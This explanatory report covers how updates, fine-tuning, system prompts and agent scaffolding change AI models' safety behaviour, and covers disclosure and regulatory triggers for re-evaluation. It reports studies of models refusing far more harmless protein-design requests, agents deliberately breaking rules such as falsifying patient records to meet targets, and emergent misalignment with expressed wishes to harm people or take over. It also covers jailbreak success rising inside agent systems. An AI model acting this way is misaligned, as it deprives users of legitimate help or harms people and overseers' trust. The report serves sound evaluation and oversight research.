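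Router researchers also have trouble matching model names with test results. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* assigns published capability scores to models from several companies. For some, it has to use the score of a stand-in, such as the open-weight model behind a hosted service or the same model without tool tuning. Stand-ins may be good enough to rank models by general ability, but they would be riskier in a safety study because additional tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests.

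The provider is in a much better position because it can log both the route and the answer. OpenAI has already used a suitable method for part of the product. In early trials of gpt-5-main, it randomly sampled responses to real users and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users, and 75% less common in responses to paying users, than with the latest GPT-4o. Sampling from all ChatGPT responses, whichever model wrote them, would give a rate for the product as a whole. If OpenAI also reported each model's share of the sensitive messages and repeated the measurement after a change to the router, readers could see whether the change had made the product safer.

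## Experiments on whether small changes to a model alter its safety

Companies seldom publish safety scores from before and after an update, so researchers change a model themselves or run the same prompts on successive official versions. Both kinds of experiment show that a small change can greatly alter safety behavior. They don't show how often commercial updates do this, because a company can retest a model and train it further before release.

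### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They trained each model for one pass through the data, then gave it 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that received the worst grade.

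| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness worked against it. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer about 20% of the time. Safety consistently suffered more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other topics.

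These models are obsolete, and a company updating its own product would normally train on many more than 1,000 safety examples. Even so, a developer can't conclude that a model still refuses harmful requests after an update just because the new training data was harmless.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it unrelated questions. Some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The measured rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

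Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 5,400 code examples. They also trained each model on secure code to subtract the effect of fine-tuning itself. In their main test, each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions.

GPT-4o became more misaligned on all six benchmarks, by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 on the main test. The 12 open models were each trained twice, changing only the random seed. Only two showed a significant effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on the ten-point scale was 0.99 in one run and 2.06 in the other, and only the larger gap was significant. So a company that repeats the same training may not get an equally safe model, although two runs are too few to measure how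 much the results vary.

In the affected runs, the models learned most of the task before they became significantly misaligned. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the checkpoint after 8 of 40 training steps had learned 93% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Later checkpoints were only slightly better at the task but much less safe. Stopping early preserved at least 90% of the task skill in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore be almost equally good at the task but very different in safety, so testing only the skill an update was meant to improve won't reveal the problem.

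Companies are unlikely to train a commercial update on insecure code, but other kinds of training have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports misalignment after training on incorrect answers in several domains and after reinforcement learning, which companies also use to update their models. It also reports that a small amount of further training on benign data can reverse the misalignment, so developers who test for it may be able to correct it.

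However, the repair may be less complete than it looks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three prevention methods. All three reduced misalignment, but it still appeared in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. A developer who retested the model without those contexts could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

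A single score can also hide what kind of misalignment a model has. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often differed greatly in which behaviors had become worse. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to the random seed.

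As a control, Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts but with good answers for 12 of the datasets, and found almost no misalignment. This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning can leave safety intact. It doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues' results, because the models, the training method and the measures were all different. It suggests that the content of the answers matters more than further training itself.

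### Safety scores across official versions

Comparisons of official releases come closer to ordinary updates, although most of these releases have new names and combine many changes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models. In each of 40 simulated jobs, the model had to meet a target that was easiest to reach by breaking a rule, for example falsifying patient records to fill a clinical trial. Each job came in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only encouraged it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model deliberately broke the rules.

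| Older and newer model | Older | Newer | Change in the rate beyond sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | No |
| Kimi K2 0905 and K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | No, but violations were less severe |
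| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | No, but violations were less severe |
| Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | No |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | No, but violations were less severe |

The rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, but only two of the rises were clearly larger than chance would produce. With so few jobs, even Gemini's drop of almost 12 points could be noise. AI judges scored every run without human checks, though in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the model had broken the rules.

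A newer version can also become more restrictive without getting better at recognizing danger. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for help with protein design, using 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set differed mainly in whether the target protein was harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous ("dual-use"). Each model answered every request five times under the same system prompt.

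| Share refused | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All requests | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, with only 6 of 703 matched answers differing, three in each direction. Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless requests, but its refusals of dual-use requests could not increase because its predecessors already refused all of them. The dual-use results alone would therefore show no change, and someone who looked only at total refusals might mistake the increase for better safety.

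Weidener and colleagues tested Anthropic's whole service, and almost all the refusals looked like they came from a standard policy filter. The change may therefore have been caused by something outside the model's weights.

Claude became less cautious in a different comparison. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models and later their successors on 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images. Human raters judged answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 harmful more often than answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral's Pixtral Large gave harmful answers less often than the older Pixtral 12B. The summary figures for these changes don't match the rates reported for each model, so only the directions are reliable. Whether a new Claude model looks safer than an old one evidently depends on the versions compared and the kind of prompt.

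Comparing only the first and last versions can miss a temporary decline. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write code that is both working and secure. Across the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap narrowed from the first version to the newest, but in a test with 50 attempts per problem it had widened in between. *RAW* (2026), which studies how users react to refusals, shows a similar reversal in GPT-4. Refusals of the riskiest prompts rose from the March 2023 release to the November release, then fell part of the way back in January 2024. The prompts came from real use, so they may have changed too.

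Other results show less change between versions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that on ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, needless refusals rose only from 6.6% with Llama-2-7B to 8.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. It concludes that one snapshot represents its model family reasonably well. That may be true for this kind of content, but the three Opus versions show that it isn't safe to assume in general.

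### System prompts, reasoning and surrounding software

A new system prompt alone can also alter refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything that might enable harm. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

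d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

Prompts that emphasized refusal gave an average c of 0.302, compared with 0.553 for prompts that emphasized answering, and c was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. The type of prompt had a much smaller effect on d′. If d′ stays at 2.4, the change in c from answering prompts to refusal prompts raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A company could therefore improve a model's score on harmful requests with a new system prompt without making the model any better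 at telling which requests are harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results for those models are tentative.

Changes to a model's prompt or weights can strengthen safety as well as weaken it. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to produce more considerate refusals cut a model's average compliance with reworded unsafe requests from 25.4% to 19.0%. Fine-tuning for the same purpose reduced compliance to 0.0%.

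The software around a model can affect its safety far more than the wording of its instructions. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with an automated attack using 50 harmful requests, both by itself and inside two systems that let it work as a scientific agent. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 60% in each agent system. Recorded refusals fell from 80% to 8% in one system and 6% in the other. The test ran only once, but a rise from 1 success to 30 is too large to be chance. A refusal score for GPT-5.5 in a chat window would be a poor guide to the safety of either system.

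Turning reasoning on or off has had smaller and less consistent effects. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares both modes in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models, and finds that the rate of open refusals changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Refusal style changed more in Qwen3-32B, which gave half as many unexplained refusals with reasoning on. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made medium-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier.

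The effects may be small because refusal is determined early in the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that, in medium-sized open models, the internal state at the first reasoning token predicts quite well whether the model will refuse. If that also holds for commercial models, cutting the reasoning budget should affect refusals less than performance on difficult tasks. But these studies mostly compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't directly test a partial cut such as the one OpenAI mistakenly made to GPT-5.2 Thinking.

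### How many prompts a comparison needs

Many of these experiments found large changes, partly because small ones are so hard to detect. Suppose a model breaks the rules on a share p₁ of prompts before an update and p₂ afterwards. If each version gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power (catching four real changes in five), z₂ is 0.84. A rise from 1% to 2% then requires

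n = 2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

| Violation rate before and after | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

The failure rate doubles in every row, but the number of prompts needed grows about tenfold each time failures become ten times rarer, because the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of failures. In each of the last three rows, the tester can expect about 23 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one, and collecting them takes more prompts when failures are rare. With Qi and colleagues' 330 prompts, a rise from 1% to 2% would produce about three failures before and seven after, and the test would miss the rise more than four times in five. By contrast, the 80 runs per model in Li and colleagues' study are about enough to detect a jump as large as the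 one from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

A perfect score leaves the same uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' 40 jobs, but the upper limit of the 95% interval for its failure rate is 8.81%. Weidener and colleagues also tested 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, making each request five times. Opus 4.7 refused all 75 times, so the interval for its refusal rate is 95.1% to 100%. That interval may be too narrow, because repeating a request shows how much the answers vary but not how the model handles other requests. If the five answers to each request always agreed, the 75 answers would count as only 15 observations, and the interval would start at about 80%.

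Testing both versions on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose an update adds failures on 1% of prompts and repairs none. Six new failures with no repairs would be statistically significant, since six random changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). About 800 prompts give an 80% chance of seeing at least six new failures. The test needs more prompts if the model's answers vary from run to run, because chance then adds changes in both directions.

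A test that reports only the average can miss a large change in one category. For example, if a benchmark has 11 equally large categories, each with a violation rate of 1%, an update could raise the rate to 5% for malware and lower it to 0.6% in the other ten without changing the overall rate. Detecting the malware increase would take about 280 prompts in that category, but a test of 2,300 prompts has only about 209 per category.

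Checking every category separately also makes false alarms more likely. With 11 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 43% even if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% among the categories fixes this, but raises the number of prompts needed to about 490 per category, or roughly 5,300 per version. Domingues and colleagues come fairly close with about 400 items per behavior. Qi and colleagues had only 30 per category, enough to detect the large losses they found but not a rise from 1% to 5%.

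## Whether published evaluations can be traced to the model being served

Even if a company tests every update with enough prompts, the results help customers only if they can tell which model was tested. For their Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall searched for that link in public documents from nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which mostly run other developers' models. They found many safety results, but none that an outsider could trace to the model serving customers.

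### What the Scorecard measured

The nine providers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The Scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, about matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. One rater answered them from public documents and ordinary API access, recording a source, a date and a quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would have agreed. The researchers searched for counterexamples wherever all nine providers scored zero, so those zeros are probably more reliable than the counts for questions on which only some providers scored.

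To look for a *chain of custody*, they took each provider's most recent safety evaluation and checked three conditions:

1. The document names a unique identifier for the model that the provider tested.
2. Customers can still call that identifier through the API.
3. The document describes the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

The chain is complete only if all three hold. Abraham and Bucknall also ask for a way to verify that the served model is the one the provider tested, and for a content policy tied to that version.

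| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Changelog notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
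| A safety evaluation that names an exact snapshot customers can call | 1 of 9, in part |
| The snapshot that runs the provider's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Most providers publish safety results, but they rarely state exactly which model produced them. The total scores are less informative about traceability because they also include things like notice periods. OpenAI scored highest (23) without naming an evaluated snapshot. Meta scored lowest (8), perhaps partly because its API was behind a waiting list for part of the study.

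### Tracing GPT-5's safety scores

OpenAI documented GPT-5 more thoroughly than most models, so it is a good case for testing whether an outsider can trace a published score to a served model. An auditor who wanted to check gpt-5-thinking's score of 99.5% on jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime would need to know which model to test. OpenAI chose the name "gpt-5-thinking" for its system card, but developers request the model as "gpt-5" or by the name of a dated snapshot. The card doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested.

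The auditor can make a good guess for the thinking model, because the API gives direct access to it and the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07" has the same date as the card. But a company may test one checkpoint and release a slightly later one, as the columns for "early" and "deployed" models in the GPT-4o card suggest. The forum request for a dated snapshot of the fast model, gpt-5-main, suggests that the auditor may not have a candidate for that model.

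Even if the guess is right, the model name in the API's reply is only OpenAI's claim about which model ran, and it doesn't identify the system prompt or the classifiers.

The auditor then needs to know which rules the grader applied. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the main metric counts answers that contain nothing disallowed by "the relevant OpenAI policy". OpenAI publishes its usage policies for the service as a whole, and Abraham and Bucknall found no policy document for a particular model version. If OpenAI revised the rules behind the metric, the same answers could score differently.

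Repeating a published evaluation requires the original prompts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers and found that only IBM had released the code and prompts needed to reproduce a risk evaluation. An auditor of GPT-5 would probably have to run a similar test, and a different result could be due to the prompts rather than a change in the model. Once OpenAI shuts down the GPT-5 snapshot in December 2026, auditors won't be able to run even a similar test on it.

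OpenAI used the same kind of label in later cards. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) labels the fast model "gpt-5.2-instant", which developers reached through the moving alias "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses the label "gpt-5.4-thinking". The dates OpenAI used to distinguish two versions of GPT-5 Instant are clearer than a family name, but a tester can't use those dates to request a model from the API. OpenAI could fix this part of the problem by adding the identifier of the tested snapshot to each card.

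### Naming a snapshot and verifying it

Anthropic comes closest to making its published evaluations fully traceable to the model it serves. It promises fixed weights behind its model identifiers, and it states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This matters little to a customer, since the highest result is a cautious estimate of what the released model can do. It matters more to someone measuring how a later model differs, because the result may come from a version that nobody outside Anthropic can call.

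Whether Anthropic deserves its zero for verification depends on the standard used. The rubric's standard is whether public information is enough to map the API model to a published evaluation. For Opus 4.7 it arguably is, if one trusts Anthropic. But in their analysis, Abraham and Bucknall require a way to verify that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers match the ones the provider tested. No provider meets that standard, and better documentation alone would not be enough to meet it. So the zeros in the last row of the table don't distinguish a provider that names its snapshot from one that gives only a family name.

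The zeros also leave out an advantage of published weights. Outsiders can run Meta's and DeepSeek's open models and compare the output with that of the companies' own services, much as Gao and colleagues did with hosted Llama models. A match would be statistical evidence, not proof, that a service runs the published weights. It would help trace an evaluation to the service only if the developer had evaluated those same weights.

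Hosting services can also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until September 10. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock offered it for another 11 months. A developer's model card that lists a model as out of service may therefore be wrong for customers who get the model elsewhere.

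### Terms that may restrict outside testing

Auditors also have to consider terms of service, which by Abraham and Bucknall's count may restrict benchmarking at six of the nine providers. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, prohibiting use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses about competing products that Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

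Their example of enforcement is from July 2025, when Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause. They write that press reports at the time listed benchmarking among the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

The six-of-nine figure therefore measures legal risk more than obstruction. If the researchers had counted only explicit bans on benchmarking, the figure would be one of nine. Outsiders regularly publish tests of these companies' models, as Weidener and colleagues did with Claude's refusals. Wan and colleagues also list Anthropic and Google among five companies that disclose giving outside researchers API credits. The clauses could still deter a cautious institution from testing at all, and a provider could invoke its terms after an unwelcome result. Cohere's ban is the most awkward because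 Cohere earned the highest share of applicable points (22 of 35).

### How reliable the counts are

The Scorecard measures only what providers disclose. A provider that reran every safety test before each update and kept perfect internal records would still get no credit for traceability if it published none of this. Abraham and Bucknall therefore warn against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct.

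A few of the numbers are also doubtful. The paper gives both "four of nine" in words and 3/9 in brackets for whether changelogs describe changes in the behavior of existing models. None of its tables includes this question, so readers would have to check the researchers' evidence spreadsheet to see which figure is right.

The scores for hosts look too generous. Six of the seven hosts got three points out of four. Only Together AI got the point for disclosing details such as quantization, so the other five must have got the point for fixed deployment identifiers. These five include Groq, despite its automatic redirects. But Abraham and Bucknall write that only Replicate lets customers confirm that they are getting the same version as before, by identifying each version with a hash of its content.

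Abraham and Bucknall also cite the 2025 Transparency Index for the claim that post-deployment disclosure is one of the weakest areas, which is only partly right. In the index, Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose little about how people use their models (an average score of 25%) and the impact of that use (29%). But companies averaged 69% on the release of models, a category that includes updates and had one of the highest averages. All 13 companies got the point for a changelog, though Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had no published protocol for versioning and retirement.

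The two audits differ on updates mainly because the Index's criterion is easier to meet. The Index gives a company the point if it publishes a changelog for its model, whereas the Scorecard also checks whether the changelog covers changes in behavior and flags those that matter for safety. Together, the audits suggest that most companies keep a changelog, but few include what a reader of a system card would need.

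The Index is stricter than the Scorecard on safety results. It gave only four of its 13 companies credit for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results at the same time as the model. The Index assessed Google on Gemini 2.5, whose model card was late, and gave it no credit, but the Scorecard counts Google as publishing safety results.

The Index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. But Wan and colleagues left only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, so the fall is poor evidence that companies became less open about updates in particular.

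### Provider practice in October 2026

The Scorecard's evidence dates largely from the spring of 2026. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides a more recent check, covering the public documentation, policies and terms of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Together AI as read on October 29. One person coded all the passages with help from a language model. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes. Four of the companies offered fixed model names, but only Anthropic promised without restrictions that the model behind them would not change. That promise doesn't cover the surrounding system.

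Some practices had changed since the Index. In 2025, Mistral had no published protocol for versioning and retirement, but by October 2026 it promised six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Facchini concludes that Mistral broke this promise in February by giving only three months' notice for "mistral-large-2411", but Mistral may have adopted the policy after that notice. The evidence that OpenAI broke its own promise is stronger. On October 14, it announced that it would shut down "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" in three months instead of the promised six, without citing safety or compliance, the exceptions in its policy.

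On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Safety results from before that date would therefore describe the current weights but an older filter. Because Anthropic disclosed the change and its date, readers can at least tell which results to question.

On October 8, Google began sending requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to "gemini-3.8-flash". It recorded the redirect in its changelog, but a customer who had matched a safety evaluation to the older name wouldn't be able to tell from the response that it came from a different model.

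Facchini also tested whether results for a dated snapshot still hold after a year. In September 2025, "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" made 5,400 decisions about how much to invest in a startup, based on a pitch with varying founder profiles. It gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. A year later, the same test under the same identifier showed a gap of €12,966, almost a quarter smaller.

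There was only one run in 2025, so variation between runs could explain part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the study, varied widely even within a single run. But when Facchini repeated the GPT-4.1 test in October 2026, the result was nearly the same as in September, so a lasting change is more likely. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but no document records such a change to GPT-4.1. With an exact identifier in a system card, readers would know which snapshot OpenAI had tested, but they would still need a recent measurement to know whether it behaves the same way.

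## When rules require a new safety evaluation after a change

The largest AI developers have written policies on when a changed model needs new safety tests, and the European Union and California have passed laws relevant to the same question. Most of these rules are meant to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks, and they largely let the company decide whether a change is big enough to require new tests. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering or less careful may therefore trigger none of them.

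### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

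The framework applies to any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a Safeguards Report, an internal document on the protections around a model and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples:

- Every frontier model it plans to release.
- An agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only employees use it.
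- A significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model, or adding significant features.
- An incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

The last example is somewhat circular, since OpenAI would usually have to test an update to find out that its capabilities had risen unexpectedly. The company says it runs safety checks before even small trials, which may be enough to notice a large jump in capabilities. But the framework requires its full set of automated capability tests only for models it already covers.

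OpenAI adds in a footnote that when it fine-tunes, distills or quantizes a model below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless the company has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This rule was more useful when few models were rated High, because it doesn't cover updates to a model already above the threshold, such as gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry.

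For a model like that, the question is whether the existing Safeguards Report still holds. OpenAI measures capability with the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. A fine-tuning update that weakened refusals would leave the measured capability unchanged, but it could undermine the Safeguards Report, which may rely on the model refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected, but a small drop in refusals would produce such evidence only if someone tested for it.

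OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases and recommends how to respond to evaluation results. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside evaluators may take part if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. The company promises to publish results for "major deployments" but doesn't define the term.

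The framework is dated April 15, 2025, nine days before OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. This version of the framework removed persuasion from the tracked capabilities. Persuasion was the GPT-4o rating that a new personality was most likely to change. OpenAI reasoned that the problem needed society-wide solutions and didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. It said it would handle manipulation through its rules for model behavior and by monitoring for misuse, but those don't require a new evaluation after each update.

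These triggers may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. This process suits a new checkpoint better than a new router or system prompt, because the models involved in those changes have already been released to the public.

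### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all started with numerical triggers based on effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work.

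The compute triggers would rarely have caught these updates, because fine-tuning a model's personality takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training. The time limits were more useful. Under Google's schedule, a model that changed as often as GPT-4o would have been due for testing about four times in its first year, however small each update was.

The newer policies depend more on judgment. In version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind commits to a risk assessment when it first releases a frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A change in tone or a lower refusal rate doesn't meet either condition. Internal governance bodies decide whether the safety case is good enough.

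Anthropic rebuilt its policy around periodic Risk Reports on its models and safeguards in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. With periodic reports, Anthropic doesn't have to notice a change before it reviews them. But users may have been using a changed system for months before the next report comes out.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep their technical documentation, including test results, up to date. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since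 August 2, 2026.

The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on updates. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined".

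OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, sets out how the company applies these rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists examples of what could require an updated Model Report, including further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents.

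The Code itself also counts material changes in a model's *propensities*, meaning what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. A personality update changes propensities by design. OpenAI's summary mentions only capabilities in its example about post-training, though the general test it quotes could still cover a change in behavior. When a signatory deliberately makes a change that meets the test, the Code requires it to complete the necessary assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

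OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in three situations:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

Under the first of these exceptions, OpenAI compares the model with the one in the last report, not with the previous checkpoint. This is good because several small changes in capability would add up. But coverage is limited, since the smaller models that free users get, such as GPT-6 Luna, are unlikely to be among the most capable. A company that releases models as often as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026 could also use the second exception fairly regularly, while the older model stays in service.

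OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, for example when it releases an updated model, to see whether a report needs an update. This is the closest any of its published rules comes to a routine check after each new checkpoint, but the word "may" makes the tests optional.

The compute threshold in the Commission's guidelines is easy to misread as a rule for these updates. It applies to a different company that modifies someone else's model. That company becomes a provider with duties of its own if

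C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the computation it used for the modification and C_orig is what the original developer used to train the model. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Few companies would spend that much on fine-tuning a chatbot, so most businesses that adapt a model never become providers.

OpenAI is already the provider of its own models, and the Commission treats the company's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so keeping an update below the one-third threshold doesn't release OpenAI from its duties. The threshold also doesn't determine which updates require a new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall point out that it mainly addresses fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system.

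### California and New York

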